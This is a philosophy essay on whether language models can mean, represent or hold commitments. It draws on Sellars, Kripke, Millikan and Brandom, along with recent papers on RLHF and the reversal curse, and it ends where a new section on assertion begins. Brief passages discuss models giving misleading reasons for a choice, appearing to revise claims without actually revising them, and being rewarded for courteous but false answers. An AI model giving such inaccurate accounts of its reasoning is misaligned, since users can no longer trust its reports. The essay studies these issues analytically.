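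Saying that a record on the tape *means* that there is a wall ahead is different from saying that it pictures one. For Sellars, the first statement classifies the record by its role under rules, just as "'Rot' means red" classifies a word. An engineer could describe the picturing completely, including the steps by which one mark leads to another, without saying what the robot *ought* to conclude from anything. The same mark might both picture a wall and mean that there is one, but picturing the wall accurately would not give it that meaning. So if someone found patterns inside the travel agent that matched the evening timetable train by train, Sellars would not take this as enough to show that it has thoughts about trains.

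Sachs doesn't say that a robot could never have them. He proposes that meaning arises when several self-correcting systems coordinate their behaviour with each other, and nothing in this proposal restricts it to animals. Sellars uses picturing to connect thought to a world that science describes without norms, but other philosophers doubt that it is needed. Valencia (2025) explains in *Reason, Nature, and the Image of Man-in-the-World* that John McDowell thinks perceptual experience already puts us in direct contact with the world, so picturing isn't needed to connect us to it.

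### Kripke's adding machine

The engineers who built Sellars's robot know what they wanted to build. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presents an argument that a machine's physical make-up does not determine what it is supposed to do. The argument struck him when he read Wittgenstein, but he does not endorse it.

Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*, which Kripke defines like this:

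x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every answer she has ever given fits quus as well as it fits plus. If she meant quus, she should now say 5. The sceptic wants to know what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. She might say that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but then the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count".

One could extend the regularity answer from actual to possible behaviour by replying that she was disposed all along to answer 125. Kripke objects that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many numbers, since some are too long for anyone to take in before dying, while plus applies to all of them. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If by "plus" she means whatever function her answers would fit, then these aren't mistakes.

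An adding machine does no better, even though it was built to add, because a real machine is finite too and can break. Suppose a wire melts and the machine prints 5 for 68 + 57. We call this a malfunction because we compare the result with the program the designer intended. A designer who wanted quus, and who relied on the wire melting at that point, would say that the machine worked perfectly, though the physics of the wire is the same in both cases. Identifying the machine with its program doesn't help either, because the program consists of symbols, and someone has to have meant something by them.

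A critic may answer that the machine computes whatever function it *would* follow if its parts never melted or wore out. Kripke argues that we can't say which conditions are ideal without assuming which function the machine is meant to compute. If the designer wanted quus, a wire that never melts would be a defect. Much of the later debate is about whether physical or biological facts can pick out the right conditions without such an assumption.

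A trained neural network makes the problem harder, because no one wrote the program that Kripke's answer appeals to. Engineers choose the network's general design, the training data and a score, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights to improve the score. Suppose the engineers train a small network on sums of numbers below 57, and it then prints 5 for 68 + 57. They will call this an error, because they wanted a network that adds. That judgment is good enough for deciding whether to use the network. But the engineers had intentions only about its output, not about particular internal states, and they may not know which internal states there are. We therefore can't use their intentions to work out what any of those states represents.

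The training score shaped the network, so it looks like a better replacement for the designer's intention, but plus and quus get the same score on every sum in the training data. With language models, the score can also conflict with what the developers want, because a model that predicts text well will predict common errors along with truths. If most travellers write that a certain ticket is refundable when it isn't, a travel agent that repeats the mistake may do well by its first training score while misinforming its users. A third possibility is that the people who use the network set the standard by treating some answers as right and correcting others. They would then be in the position of Sellars's trainers, though it is a further question whether such training gives a language model norms of its own.

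### Does correctness imply an "ought"?

Kripke also holds that what a person means by "plus" determines what she *should* answer, whatever she will actually answer. Many philosophers have concluded that meaning and content are normative. A common argument is that if "red" means red, then it is correct to apply the word to red things and incorrect to apply it to others. Since "correct" is a normative word, the argument goes, the meaning of "red" implies something about how people ought to use it.

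Anandi Hattiangadi, in "Is Meaning Normative?" (2006), and Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, in "Against Content Normativity" (2009), accept the premise but reject the inference. In the premise, "correct" can mean simply "true". Being true is a way of meeting a standard, and something can meet a standard without obliging anyone to do anything. If a suitcase meets an airline's size limit for cabin bags, it doesn't follow that its owner ought to take it into the cabin. Or suppose that the user's host is tired of company and tells her, falsely, that the last train to Leeds has been cancelled. He may have done wrong by being dishonest, but he has not misused the word "cancelled", since the lie works only because the word keeps its usual meaning.

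The supposed obligation is also hard to state. Nobody can believe every truth, so people can't be obliged to believe whatever is true. Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007) point out that some truths would become false as soon as someone believed them, such as "it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining". A weaker norm that only forbids false beliefs avoids these problems, but it doesn't require anyone to believe anything.

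Papineau (1999) accepts that there are many truths about how people ought to make judgements, but denies that judgement has its own kind of normativity. He derives all such norms from moral or personal values. If he is right, they pose no special problem for a scientific explanation of the mind.

Defenders reply that a false belief is defective *as a belief*, even if it is useful, whereas supposing something false for the sake of argument is fine. Paul Boghossian argues in "The Normativity of Content" (2003) that we understand content through its role in belief, so the norm on belief extends to content. This argument helps the defenders only if the defect in a false belief implies something about what one ought to believe, and the critics deny that it does.

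Glüer and Wikforss also argue that rules could not be what gives thoughts their content. To be guided by a rule, a thinker must already have thoughts about what it requires, and those thoughts need content too. If the rule doesn't guide her, it seems to explain nothing. Sellars's trainee escapes this dilemma because a rule she doesn't grasp still shapes her behaviour through people who do grasp it. But the trainers' own thoughts also need content, so the problem of the first trainers returns.

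He can also agree with the critics that what a speaker's words mean doesn't by itself oblige her to do anything, since a rule of criticism is not addressed to her. The remaining dispute is about why her words have one correctness condition rather than another. The critics' argument doesn't settle this, because it starts from a word that already means something. If facts that involve no "ought" can determine that someone means plus, they can also explain why 5 would be an error. But if there are no such facts, the case for norms is much stronger than the simple argument from "correct" makes it look.

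### Selected functions

Millikan thinks facts about history are enough. Her theory, first set out at length in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), starts from what things are for. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Pumping is their function because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this is why animals with hearts survived and had offspring with hearts. The noise is not a function of the heart because it doesn't explain why those animals survived and reproduced. Something can also have a function that it rarely performs. Most sperm never reach an egg, but reaching one is part of what sperm are for.

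Millikan applies this to Kripke's problem in "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox" (1990). When a male hoverfly sees a female pass, he turns by an angle that depends on where her image falls on his eye and how fast it is moving, which puts him on course to intercept her. One can write a formula for this turn, but one can also write a "quoverfly" formula that agrees with it for every turn the fly's ancestors made and differs in some case that never arose. Millikan argues that only the first formula explains how those ancestors caught mates, because the exception contributed nothing to their success. A male who turns the wrong way has therefore made an error, although no fly knows the formula and no one designed the fly.

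If the sceptic asks why the simpler formula gives the better explanation, the problem is no longer about meaning in particular, because scientists choose between explanations in this way everywhere. A more damaging objection is that history may not settle which function a state has. The frog's state that responds to passing flies might have the function of indicating flies, food, or small dark moving things. Millikan answers by looking at how the rest of the animal uses the state. The frog's digestion benefits only if what it catches is food, so the state is about food. Critics doubt that this rule always gives a single answer, or the right one.

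Sellars's later work comes close to part of this. In "Mental Events" (1981) he describes animals as map-makers, says that natural selection can produce such abilities, as in bees, and allows that a creature without language can be aware of something *as* something. This appears to contradict his psychological nominalism, which ties such awareness to language. O'Shea reconciles the two by separating sources of correctness. A sensory state can represent a red cube well or badly by standards that come from natural selection, while the judgement that there is a red cube on the table is judged by standards of reasoning. Human perception involves both. Millikan goes further and doubts that standards of reasoning are irreducible, and Brandom resists giving natural representation any such role. O'Shea finds the grounds for both positions suspect.

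If training can play the role of natural selection, Millikan's account could take the place of an appeal to the designer's intention for a neural network. Suppose training strengthened a state in the travel agent because the state was active when a text reported a cancellation, and this helped to predict the rest of the text. If a notice about a different train later activated the state, it would misrepresent the 18:10, even though no engineer had ever thought about that state. Exactly what it misrepresents would depend on which of its effects led training to strengthen it.

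Whether the small network malfunctioned when it printed 5 for 68 + 57 can depend on how it works inside. If it got its training sums right by adding the digits and carrying, it has a mechanism for adding, and 5 is a malfunction. If it stored a table of answers, nothing in it ever had the function of adding, and 68 + 57 is just not in the table. The training sums and scores could be identical in both cases.

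## Brandom on commitment and entitlement

Robert Brandom explains error by how people treat each other, whereas Millikan explains it by what a creature's states did for its ancestors. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom develops Sellars's remarks about roles and rules into a general theory of language, in which speakers commit themselves by what they say and hold each other to those commitments.

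He arrives at this by asking what the two failed accounts of rules have in common. Under regulism every norm is an explicit rule, and under regularism it is a mere regularity, so neither allows for a norm that people observe without ever having stated it. Passengers waiting for a train may glare at someone who pushes in, though none of them has heard a rule about queues. Brandom says such a norm is implicit in their practice. They can treat pushing in as wrong before anyone says what is wrong with it, and the book's title refers to the later step of saying it.

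### What a claim does

One of Brandom's examples is the old British practice of "taking the queen's shilling". A man who accepted the coin from a recruiting officer had enlisted, and if he then went home the army could punish him as a deserter. How other people could now properly treat him mattered more than what he was thinking as he took the coin.

Making a claim works in a similar way. When the travel agent tells the user that the 18:10 is cancelled, it commits itself to that claim and to whatever follows from it. It also licenses her to rely on the claim and, if her host doubts her, to refer him to the agent. The agent has to show that it is entitled to the claim if someone properly challenges it, though usually nobody does. Brandom holds that many claims have entitlement by default and keep it until there is a reason to question them, and that a challenger may have to justify the challenge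 too. Justification therefore doesn't need an endless chain of further claims.

To believe something, in Brandom's sense, is to hold a commitment of this kind. He mostly avoids the word "belief" because it covers both what a person would acknowledge and what that commits her to. Someone who accepts the axioms of geometry is committed to theorems she has never heard of. Being committed is a status, more like owing money than having a headache, and people can be wrong about what they are committed to.

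Brandom also treats intentions as commitments, but they are commitments to do something. Suppose the agent reasons, "Only the 19:05 will get her there for dinner, so I shall book the 19:05." Brandom thinks this inference can be good as it stands, though many philosophers would add a desire to get her there as a missing premise. On this account, to say that the agent wants her to get to dinner is to attribute to it a pattern of such inferences, from "only this will get her there" to "I shall do this". We can therefore credit the agent with a desire without having to find an urge inside the machine.

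### Material inference and incompatibility

Brandom's account of what follows from a claim starts from material inference rather than formal logic. A material inference, a term he takes from Sellars, is one whose goodness depends on the content of its non-logical words. For example, "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton, so Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh" is a good inference because of what "west" and "east" mean. People can make this inference without thinking of a further premise about west and east, though a logician might object that it needs one. And if every inference needed its own principle as a premise, the inference with that premise added would need another.

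Brandom explains formal validity in terms of material inference. An inference is formally valid if it is good and stays good however we replace its non-logical words. Logical words let people state the inferences they already make. Someone who says "If the operator posts a cancellation, the train won't run" has turned a habit of inference into a claim that others can dispute.

MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, picks out three relations as Brandom's most basic semantic notions:

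- An inference preserves commitment if commitment to the premises counts as commitment to the conclusion. "The 18:10 is cancelled" is related in this way to "Nobody can board the 18:10 tonight".
- An inference preserves entitlement if entitlement to the premises counts, unless something defeats it, as entitlement to the conclusion. A posted cancellation entitles people to say that the train is cancelled, though operators occasionally post one by mistake.
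- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other, as with "The 18:10 is cancelled" and "The 18:10 will run".

For Brandom, the content of a claim consists of its place in this network, the circumstances in which someone may properly make the claim, and the actions it can justify.

### The parrot

Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "That's red" in front of red things as reliably as a person does. Brandom denies that the parrot has the concept of red, because it only responds reliably to its surroundings, like Sellars's thermometer. A person who says "That's red" is committed to the thing being coloured, cannot also be entitled to call it green, and may have to defend the claim if someone questions the lighting. The parrot does not treat anything as following from its squawk or counting against it.

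Brandom uses the parrot to distinguish sentience from sapience. Sentience is awareness in the sense of being awake and able to feel, as cats are. Sapience is understanding, which he ties to the ability to give reasons and ask for them. On his account, nobody can have just one concept, since a concept consists partly in its relations to others. MacFarlane notes that Jerry Fodor thought a creature could in principle have only one.

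When a dog runs to the door at the sound of its lead, Brandom can allow that people usefully describe it as believing that a walk is coming. But he denies that the dog has a belief in the sense in which its owner does, since nobody can ask the dog to justify the belief or hold it to what follows from it. Some readers may feel that this sets too high a standard for belief. Whether the owner's kind of belief is the only real kind or one among several is partly a question of how to use the word, but the difference in accountability exists however we use it.

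### Keeping score

Brandom compares a conversation to a game in which every player keeps score on every other. He borrows the comparison from David Lewis, but Brandom's game has no official score. In the simplest version, which MacFarlane describes, a player's score is a list of the claims she is committed to, with a star beside each one she is entitled to.

Suppose the travel agent can keep score. The user knows that the 18:10 is the only evening train with a dining car, and the agent doesn't. The table shows what each of them lists as the agent's commitments as the conversation goes on.

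| Move | On the user's score | On the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent says that the 18:10 is cancelled | The 18:10 is cancelled ★ The dining-car train is cancelled ★ | The 18:10 is cancelled ★ |
| 2. The user produces a notice that the 18:10 will run | The 18:10 is cancelled. The dining-car train is cancelled. | The 18:10 is cancelled ★ |
| 3a. The agent defends its claim and the user accepts the defence | The 18:10 is cancelled ★ The dining-car train is cancelled ★ The operator cancelled it at 17:40 ★ | The 18:10 is cancelled ★ The operator cancelled it at 17:40 ★ |
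| 3b. Or the agent withdraws and agrees that the train will run | The 18:10 will run ★ The dining-car train will run ★ | The 18:10 will run ★ |

The scores differ from the start because each scorekeeper uses what she herself accepts to work out what follows from a claim. After the first move, the user also adds the cancellation to her own commitments, on the agent's authority.

Because of her notice, she now claims that the train will run, so she has to drop her earlier commitment or lose both stars. An appropriate challenge removes the other player's default entitlement, so on her score the agent is still committed to the claim that the train is cancelled but no longer entitled to it. The agent takes her notice to be out of date, so on its score her challenge isn't appropriate, and she is committed to the claim that the train will run but has no star for it.

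The agent replies that the operator posted the user's notice that morning and cancelled the train at 17:40. The user accepts that a later posting overrides an earlier one, so she restores the star and withdraws her own claim. If she didn't believe there was a later posting, the two scores would still differ, and nobody would be responsible for settling the disagreement. If the agent withdraws its claim instead, the cancellation and its consequences come off both lists. The agent is still committed to the seat on the 19:05, but it no longer has its reason for that plan and ought to reconsider it.

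MacFarlane points out that the scoreboard records which claims a player is committed and entitled to, but not the player's grounds for making them, which the user may care about. In his example, Tom says that an apple is ripe and, when challenged, adds that it is a Winesap and red. His scorekeeper thinks this supports the claim and so restores his entitlement, even if Tom never made the connection. Likewise, if the agent picked the 19:05 for its price, it could still cite the 17:40 cancellation and satisfy the user that its choice was justified. The score would be correct, but the word "because" in the agent's message would still be misleading. Brandom can explain how a reason justifies a booking much better than he can explain what it is to book *for* that reason.

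MacFarlane concludes that Brandom's norms apply to keeping score rather than to drawing conclusions. He draws on Gilbert Harman, who observed that if q follows from p, a person who accepts p may do better to give up p than to infer q. Brandom has since adopted Harman's distinction. *Reasoning and Representing* (Brandom 2025) separates relations of implication from the practice of inferring, and its minimal model of a language contains acts of assertion and denial that express attitudes of accepting and rejecting. This makes the theory clearer, but it still doesn't connect a reason to the act it is supposed to explain.

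### Belief "of" and belief "that"

Since the two scores differ, the user needs a way to report the agent's commitments without confusing them with her own. Brandom argues that two forms of belief report let her do this. If she says "It believes *that* the 18:10 is cancelled", she describes the commitment in terms the agent would accept. If she says "It believes *of* the dining-car train that it is cancelled", she takes responsibility for the description "the dining-car train", which the agent might reject or never have come across. Everyday English doesn't always distinguish the two forms, but people can use them this way when they want to be clear.

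This helps with the agent that avoids "the 18:10" yet recommends "the train with the dining car". On the user's score, the agent has committed itself to incompatible claims about one train and is entitled to neither, but on its own score the claims don't conflict. The user can use both scores without deciding which one gives the real content of the agent's belief. She needs the "of" report to work out what she can learn about trains from its words, and the "that" report to predict what it will say next.

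Reports of knowledge also combine the two perspectives. If the user says that the agent knows the 18:10 is cancelled, she attributes a commitment to the agent, treats the agent as entitled to it, and undertakes the same commitment herself. She could say this after the first move but not after the second. Brandom can therefore agree with Sellars that calling a state knowledge places it in the space of reasons, and he adds that the speaker also endorses the claim.

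### Can everyone be wrong?

A community can agree on something and still be wrong, as when every passenger in a station is mistaken about a train. The view that people are committed only because others treat them as committed may seem to rule this out, by making whatever a community agrees on correct.

Brandom denies that the community decides what is correct. He points out that only its individual members keep score, and each of them distinguishes what others accept from what is so. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he separates two ways of asking whether a claim is correct: whether the speaker had good enough grounds to be free of blame, and whether things are as she says. He holds that any adequate theory of meaning must explain the second as well as the first.

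His explanation relies on incompatibility. "There is ice on the line" is compatible with nobody having any evidence of ice, but "Someone is entitled to claim that there is ice on the line" is not. So the two claims differ in content, and anyone who understands them can see that being true differs from being justified. The same test separates "There is ice on the line" from "Everyone thinks there is ice on the line".

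The world also affects what people are committed to. Someone who says that a coin is copper is committed to its melting at about 1,084 °C, even if she and everyone she knows would guess a lower figure. This is a good answer to the charge that Brandom reduces truth to agreement. But it doesn't provide an impartial standpoint from which to compare the scores with the facts, because anyone who says that the community is wrong about copper is making a claim about copper that others can challenge. Likewise, anyone who says what an artificial system is committed to is keeping score, and others can challenge that claim too.

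### Does scorekeeping presuppose belief?

A more damaging objection is that Brandom's explanation is circular. He explains what it is to have beliefs by saying that others treat the believer as committed, but treating someone as committed looks like believing something about them.

Brandom replies that treating an act as correct or incorrect is, in the first place, something people do. He imagines a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show the right kind of leaf, and the others beat anyone who enters without one. In doing so, they treat the leaf as a licence, even if they have no concept of a licence. But this risks becoming regularism again, since it may only replace a regular pattern of entering with a regular pattern of beating. To avoid that, Brandom says that people can also punish wrongly, and that some punishments just change a person's status, for instance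 by barring her from a festival. He accepts that on this account there are "norms all the way down". He wants to explain belief in terms of norms, but he doesn't claim to explain norms in terms of anything else.

His critics doubt that he achieves even this. Daniel Laurier, in *Pragmatics, Pittsburgh style* (2008), lists non-circularity among the aims of Brandom's account and asks how far the account succeeds. In *Making "Reasons" Explicit* (2009), Laurier argues against Brandom that commitment and entitlement can't be analogous to obligation and permission, and doubts whether commitment is a normative notion at all. One difficulty with the analogy is that whatever is obligatory is usually understood to be permitted too, but after the second move the user lists the agent as committed to a claim to which it isn't entitled.

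MacFarlane distinguishes a modest aim from an ambitious one. The modest aim is to show that concepts such as meaning serve only to explain how people should use language. He thinks that Davidson, who explains meaning through truth rather than inference, could accept that. The ambitious aim is to define meaning in terms that we could understand without it, and MacFarlane finds it unclear that Brandom manages this. The hut example suggests why: a guard can enforce the rule about leaves without understanding any claim, but a person who keeps score in a conversation has to know which claims exclude which others. Brandom can say that understanding a claim just is being able to keep score on it. In that case, people acquire both abilities together, and he has described what having beliefs consists in without showing how to get to beliefs from anything simpler.

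### Brandom on artificial intelligence

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom asks whether a machine's ability to speak could be built from something simpler. The book's chapter on artificial intelligence began as a lecture. *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism* (Brandom 2007) opens by combining an account of what someone must do to count as saying something with an account of the vocabulary in which we can specify what they must do. If a programming language could specify everything that a speaker must be able to do, then running the right program would be enough for speaking, and Brandom thinks that anything that can really speak can think.

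Brandom asks whether the ability to take part in a language can be broken down, by an algorithm, into abilities that a creature could have without any language. He distinguishes this from the older idea that thinking is manipulating symbols. An algorithm here determines which simple ability a system exercises next, depending on the result of the last one, just as long division consists of multiplications and subtractions in a certain order. The simple abilities may include seeing and grasping things, so it is no objection that intelligence depends on bodily skill.

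Brandom doubts that such a breakdown is possible, because anyone who acquires a new belief has to revise others, and which ones depends on everything else she believes. News of a strike in France is irrelevant to the 18:10 until she learns that the driver is stuck in Lille. She also has to be able to ignore endless facts that she could consider. Fodor, for example, invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. When he turns it on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and no sensible person updates her beliefs about all of them.

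The argument then runs as follows:

1. Anyone who takes part in a language must be able to update her beliefs, and so to ignore most of what she could consider.
2. No one can ignore what she cannot attend to.
3. Only a language user can attend to properties as complex as being a fridgeon, because describing them takes names and predicates that she can combine without limit.
4. So nothing could have this ability to ignore before it had a language, and the ability is a poor candidate for being built out of simpler ones.

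The last step is weak, because the first three show only that a creature without language couldn't already have the ability to ignore what is irrelevant. A suitable arrangement of simpler abilities might still produce language and that ability together, just as a calculator can add although none of its components can. Brandom would have to show that selecting what is relevant differs from addition in this way, and the difficulty of programming it is evidence for this but doesn't prove it.

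He describes training as another way to acquire an ability. A teacher starts with what pupils can already do, responds to their attempts and gradually shapes a new ability. No algorithm needs to connect the old ability with the new one, and people find out by trying which courses of training work, and for whom. Most children who can hold a pencil can learn to write numerals this way.

The two routes are easy to tell apart in people, but a neural network combines them. Its makers train it, but it is also a program that carries out an enormous number of multiplications and additions, none of which requires a language. If such a network could update its beliefs as a speaker must, it would have acquired that ability through training, and its program would also break the ability down into an algorithm of simpler steps, which Brandom thought implausible.

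## Whether a language model can hold commitments

When the travel agent tells the user that the 18:10 is cancelled, the user may treat the agent as committed to that claim, draw conclusions from the claim and complain if the agent contradicts itself. But people can keep score in this way on things that hold no commitments. A reader can work out what a horoscope implies, and notice that it conflicts with last week's, without thinking that the horoscope owes her a defence, though its author might. Philosophers who accept much of Brandom's theory disagree about whether a language model is more like the horoscope or the author.

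### The argument from statistical patterns

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, reports and defends an argument that language models neither understand language nor assert anything. As he presents it, the argument of the original article runs like this:

1. To understand a claim is to take part in a practice whose members treat each other as committed and entitled, and judge what they say as correct or incorrect.
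2. Taking part requires responding to norms of inference as norms. Behaving in ways that happen to fit them isn't enough.
3. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, and later training adjusts these tendencies without adding anything of a different kind.
4. So a language model does not respond to norms of inference, and it does not understand what it produces.
5. To assert something is to undertake a commitment, which requires understanding. So a language model asserts nothing.

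The first premise follows Brandom (2018). The second applies his criticism of regularism and explains why Sambrotta thinks better answers could never settle the matter. A system's replies might merely conform to the norms, no matter how closely they match a competent speaker's.

Only the third premise is specifically about language models, and it comes close to the redescription fallacy. A network learns to predict words, but the words in its training text follow one another partly because the people who wrote them were drawing inferences. After a report that a train is cancelled, sentences about refunds and later trains are common, and sentences about boarding it are rare. A system that predicts such text well will therefore track many inferences. Sambrotta can accept this and reply that tracking inferences still isn't answering to a norm. But then it doesn't matter that the patterns are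 statistical, since a system that conformed for any other reason would also fail the second premise. Sambrotta still needs to explain what human speakers have in addition to the patterns.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, reach a similar conclusion without appealing to norms. They argue that an output has meaning only if its producer has intentions of the right kind, which language models lack. They reject the replies that a model could defer to human speakers instead and that conceptual roles are enough to fix meaning. Brandom can't use this argument as it stands, because he takes an intention to be a kind of commitment. He would have to show that a model can't hold commitments before denying that it has intentions.

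### The case that a model could understand

Ryan Simonelli defends the opposite view in "Sapience without Sentience" (2026), which takes an inferentialist approach to language models. He proposes that understanding could occur without feeling, though many philosophers assume that only a creature that can feel could understand anything. Brandom's parrot suggests why an inferentialist might agree with Simonelli. The parrot can see and feel but has not mastered inferences, and a system without sensations might master them.

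Sambrotta answers that models lack accountability as well as feeling, and that nothing can understand without being accountable. This doesn't refute the proposal, since one can require accountability without requiring feeling. But the proposal leaves open the harder question of whether a model can be accountable.

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) make the milder claim that Brandom's theory describes how these models handle language better than theories that explain meaning through truth or through which words tend to appear together. A language model learns material inferences, such as the step from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit", directly from text, without anyone coding the rules of logic into it. It also works out what a pronoun refers to from other words, without observing the world. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy",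 a model that Arai and Tsugawa examined links "it" strongly to "that" and "pig" through attention, the mechanism that weighs how much each token bears on the others.

Arai and Tsugawa also argue that such a model has no guaranteed connection to the world. If someone replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training text, they expect the model would come to "believe" the second sentence. The example also shows how far a text-only model is from Brandom's speakers. For Brandom, the content of a claim includes the circumstances in which someone may properly make it, such as seeing an apple. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that a model without perception fits a more extreme theory than Brandom's, though a model that also processes images might fit his. They also credit Brandom with the view that agreement within a community determines truth, which he denies. A child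 who had only heard that apples are rainbow-colored could look at one and object. Similarly, the travel agent can consult the live timetable and find that what it learned in training is out of date.

They leave open whether language models are sapient. Their claim is about which theory of meaning suits the models, so someone could accept it and still hold that the models understand nothing.

### What human feedback corrects

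If human speakers have more than patterns, they presumably get it from being brought up among people who correct them. Developers correct language models too, so it matters what this correction consists in. In the usual method, human raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that agrees with the raters' choices. Arai and Tsugawa give the quantity that this training makes as small as possible:

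L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the request, y₁ is the answer the raters preferred, y₂ is the other answer, and r is the score. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all comparisons. L is small when the preferred answers score much higher than the others. In the last step, an automatic procedure adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

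This formula does not distinguish a wrong answer from a less welcome one. If both answers say that the 18:10 is running when it isn't, the rater will probably prefer the more courteous one, and training will make answers like it more likely. A rater who rejects an answer because it is false is applying a standard of truth, but the comparison records her choice without her reason.

Arai and Tsugawa treat negative feedback as a sanction in Brandom's sense. Sambrotta disagrees, because he thinks that treating a performance as wrong means holding the speaker answerable for it, which is more than sorting outputs into better and worse. His view fits what most raters do, since they judge the output as a product, much as a taster judges wine, and don't hold the model answerable for it.

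Feedback could count as correcting a language model even if it only shifts the probabilities of the model's outputs. When a parent smiles at a child who says "red", the smile also changes the child's brain and makes some of her future utterances more likely than others. Any difference between the two cases must lie in how the trainers treat the learner or in what the learner becomes able to do.

Children and language models are corrected in somewhat different ways. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, cites Roberta Golinkoff's finding that about half of the attempts by children aged 12 to 18 months to communicate led to repair, the back-and-forth by which people sort out a misunderstanding. The adult treats the child's noise as an attempt to say something and shows her how to say it, and the child tries again. Adults do this well before she can defend anything she says,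 so they treat her as answerable before she is. When a language model is trained on human ratings, raters compare finished answers, and the network changes later and in bulk.

Schlangen also distinguishes conforming to norms from participating in them. A participant can cite a norm as her reason, ask others for their reasons, and dispute a correction by asking "Says who?" He thought that the language systems of 2022 could only conform, because engineers had trained them to match a set of correct answers. This is less clear now that chatbots give reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, as Sambrotta himself observes. In one training method that Arai and Tsugawa describe, language models replace the raters and assess each other's answers, although engineers still decide what the assessments are for. The training of language models therefore doesn't show that they can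 only conform, and their behavior in conversation is better evidence of whether they can participate.

### Following up, revising and paying for mistakes

Holding a commitment in Brandom's sense involves at least three abilities: tracking what follows from one's claims, revising them when challenged, and bearing the consequences of being wrong. These abilities develop together in people, so philosophers have had little reason to separate them, but artificial agents have them to very different degrees.

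Language models are best at the first. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on true-or-false questions that require logical deduction. Performance improved over both intervals. They attribute the first improvement to hidden instructions that make a model write out intermediate steps, and the second to training models to reason this way. But the questions test formal logic, and Brandom thinks material inference is more basic.

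Models have had odd gaps in their material inferences. *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction* (Ishita, 2026) discusses one called the "reversal curse". Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who described it in 2023, asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the child from the parent only 33% of the time. A person who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother may also fail to recall him when given Pfeiffer's name, but wouldn't need new evidence to accept that he is her son. The models they tested could make the reversal when the original statement was in the prompt. So the travel agent may draw conclusions from a notice it has just read that it would not draw from the same fact learned only in training.

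Revising under challenge is harder to assess. Muhammad (2026) gives a small example in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. In November 2025 he asked Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It answered that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions can provide "genuine comfort" but carry risks such as dependency, and that governments should regulate them rather than ban them. He then asked it to reconsider the question in terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It agreed that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, arguing that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them.

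Finally, Muhammad told the model to assume that long-term studies had found that the companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model described a "significant tension" with its earlier claims and wrote that severe, widespread harm would make a ban easier to defend. But it never described its claim about comfort as false. Muhammad concludes that the model could describe revising its claims without actually revising them.

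One conversation can't support a conclusion about language models in general, or even about this one, which might have answered differently on another day. The last test is also hard to interpret because Muhammad stipulated the studies, and someone asked to suppose that her evidence is wrong need not withdraw what she said about the real world. Muhammad anticipates this objection and replies that the model used its caution to avoid any commitment. He may be right, but a fairer test would give the model evidence it had reason to accept.

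Muhammad also considers the objection that many people would hedge in the same way. He replies that others can hold a person to what she said last week, whereas nothing binds the model to its earlier answers. This is a good point, but his test could not detect this difference. A model that had replied "I was wrong about comfort" would have passed the test and been no more bound by its words than before.

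Tools and memory let a system change what it does, as well as what it says, when it withdraws a claim. Suppose the operator reinstates the 18:10 at 17:55. An agent that stores its messages can look up what it told the user, send her a correction, offer to change her seat and check whether she still needs the bus. If the developer has cleared its memory, the agent has no record of its claim, but the user may still have the message and be able to show it to the agent. People also forget what they have said, and others use this kind of evidence to hold them to it. Developers can build agents that do all of this, but how consistently any of them does so needs separate testing.

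The agent does worst on bearing consequences. If the user misses dinner because of its mistake, it doesn't go hungry or pay her back. Schlangen concludes that the organisations that deploy such systems must take responsibility for the systems' "commitments", since the systems can't "suffer the consequences". Courts may well agree. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

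In *If God Looked Into AIs* (2023), Sambrotta argues that this failing prevents present systems from using language at all. He says that following a rule requires training by people who can hold the learner responsible, and that people can't do this to something that doesn't experience punishment as punishment. But sanctions in Brandom's sense needn't hurt, since some just change what a person may do. A firm that finds its travel agent unreliable can likewise withdraw its permission to book without approval, and users can stop taking its word. Both change the agent's status. Calling them penalties is still odd if losing the permission makes no difference to anything the agent is trying to do.

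### Whether the agent's message is an assertion

People rely on what language models produce, draw conclusions from it and correct it. Leighton asks in *Do LLMs Speak?* whether a model has said something when it answers a question with "The capital of France is Paris". Philosophers have suggested at least four answers for the travel agent.

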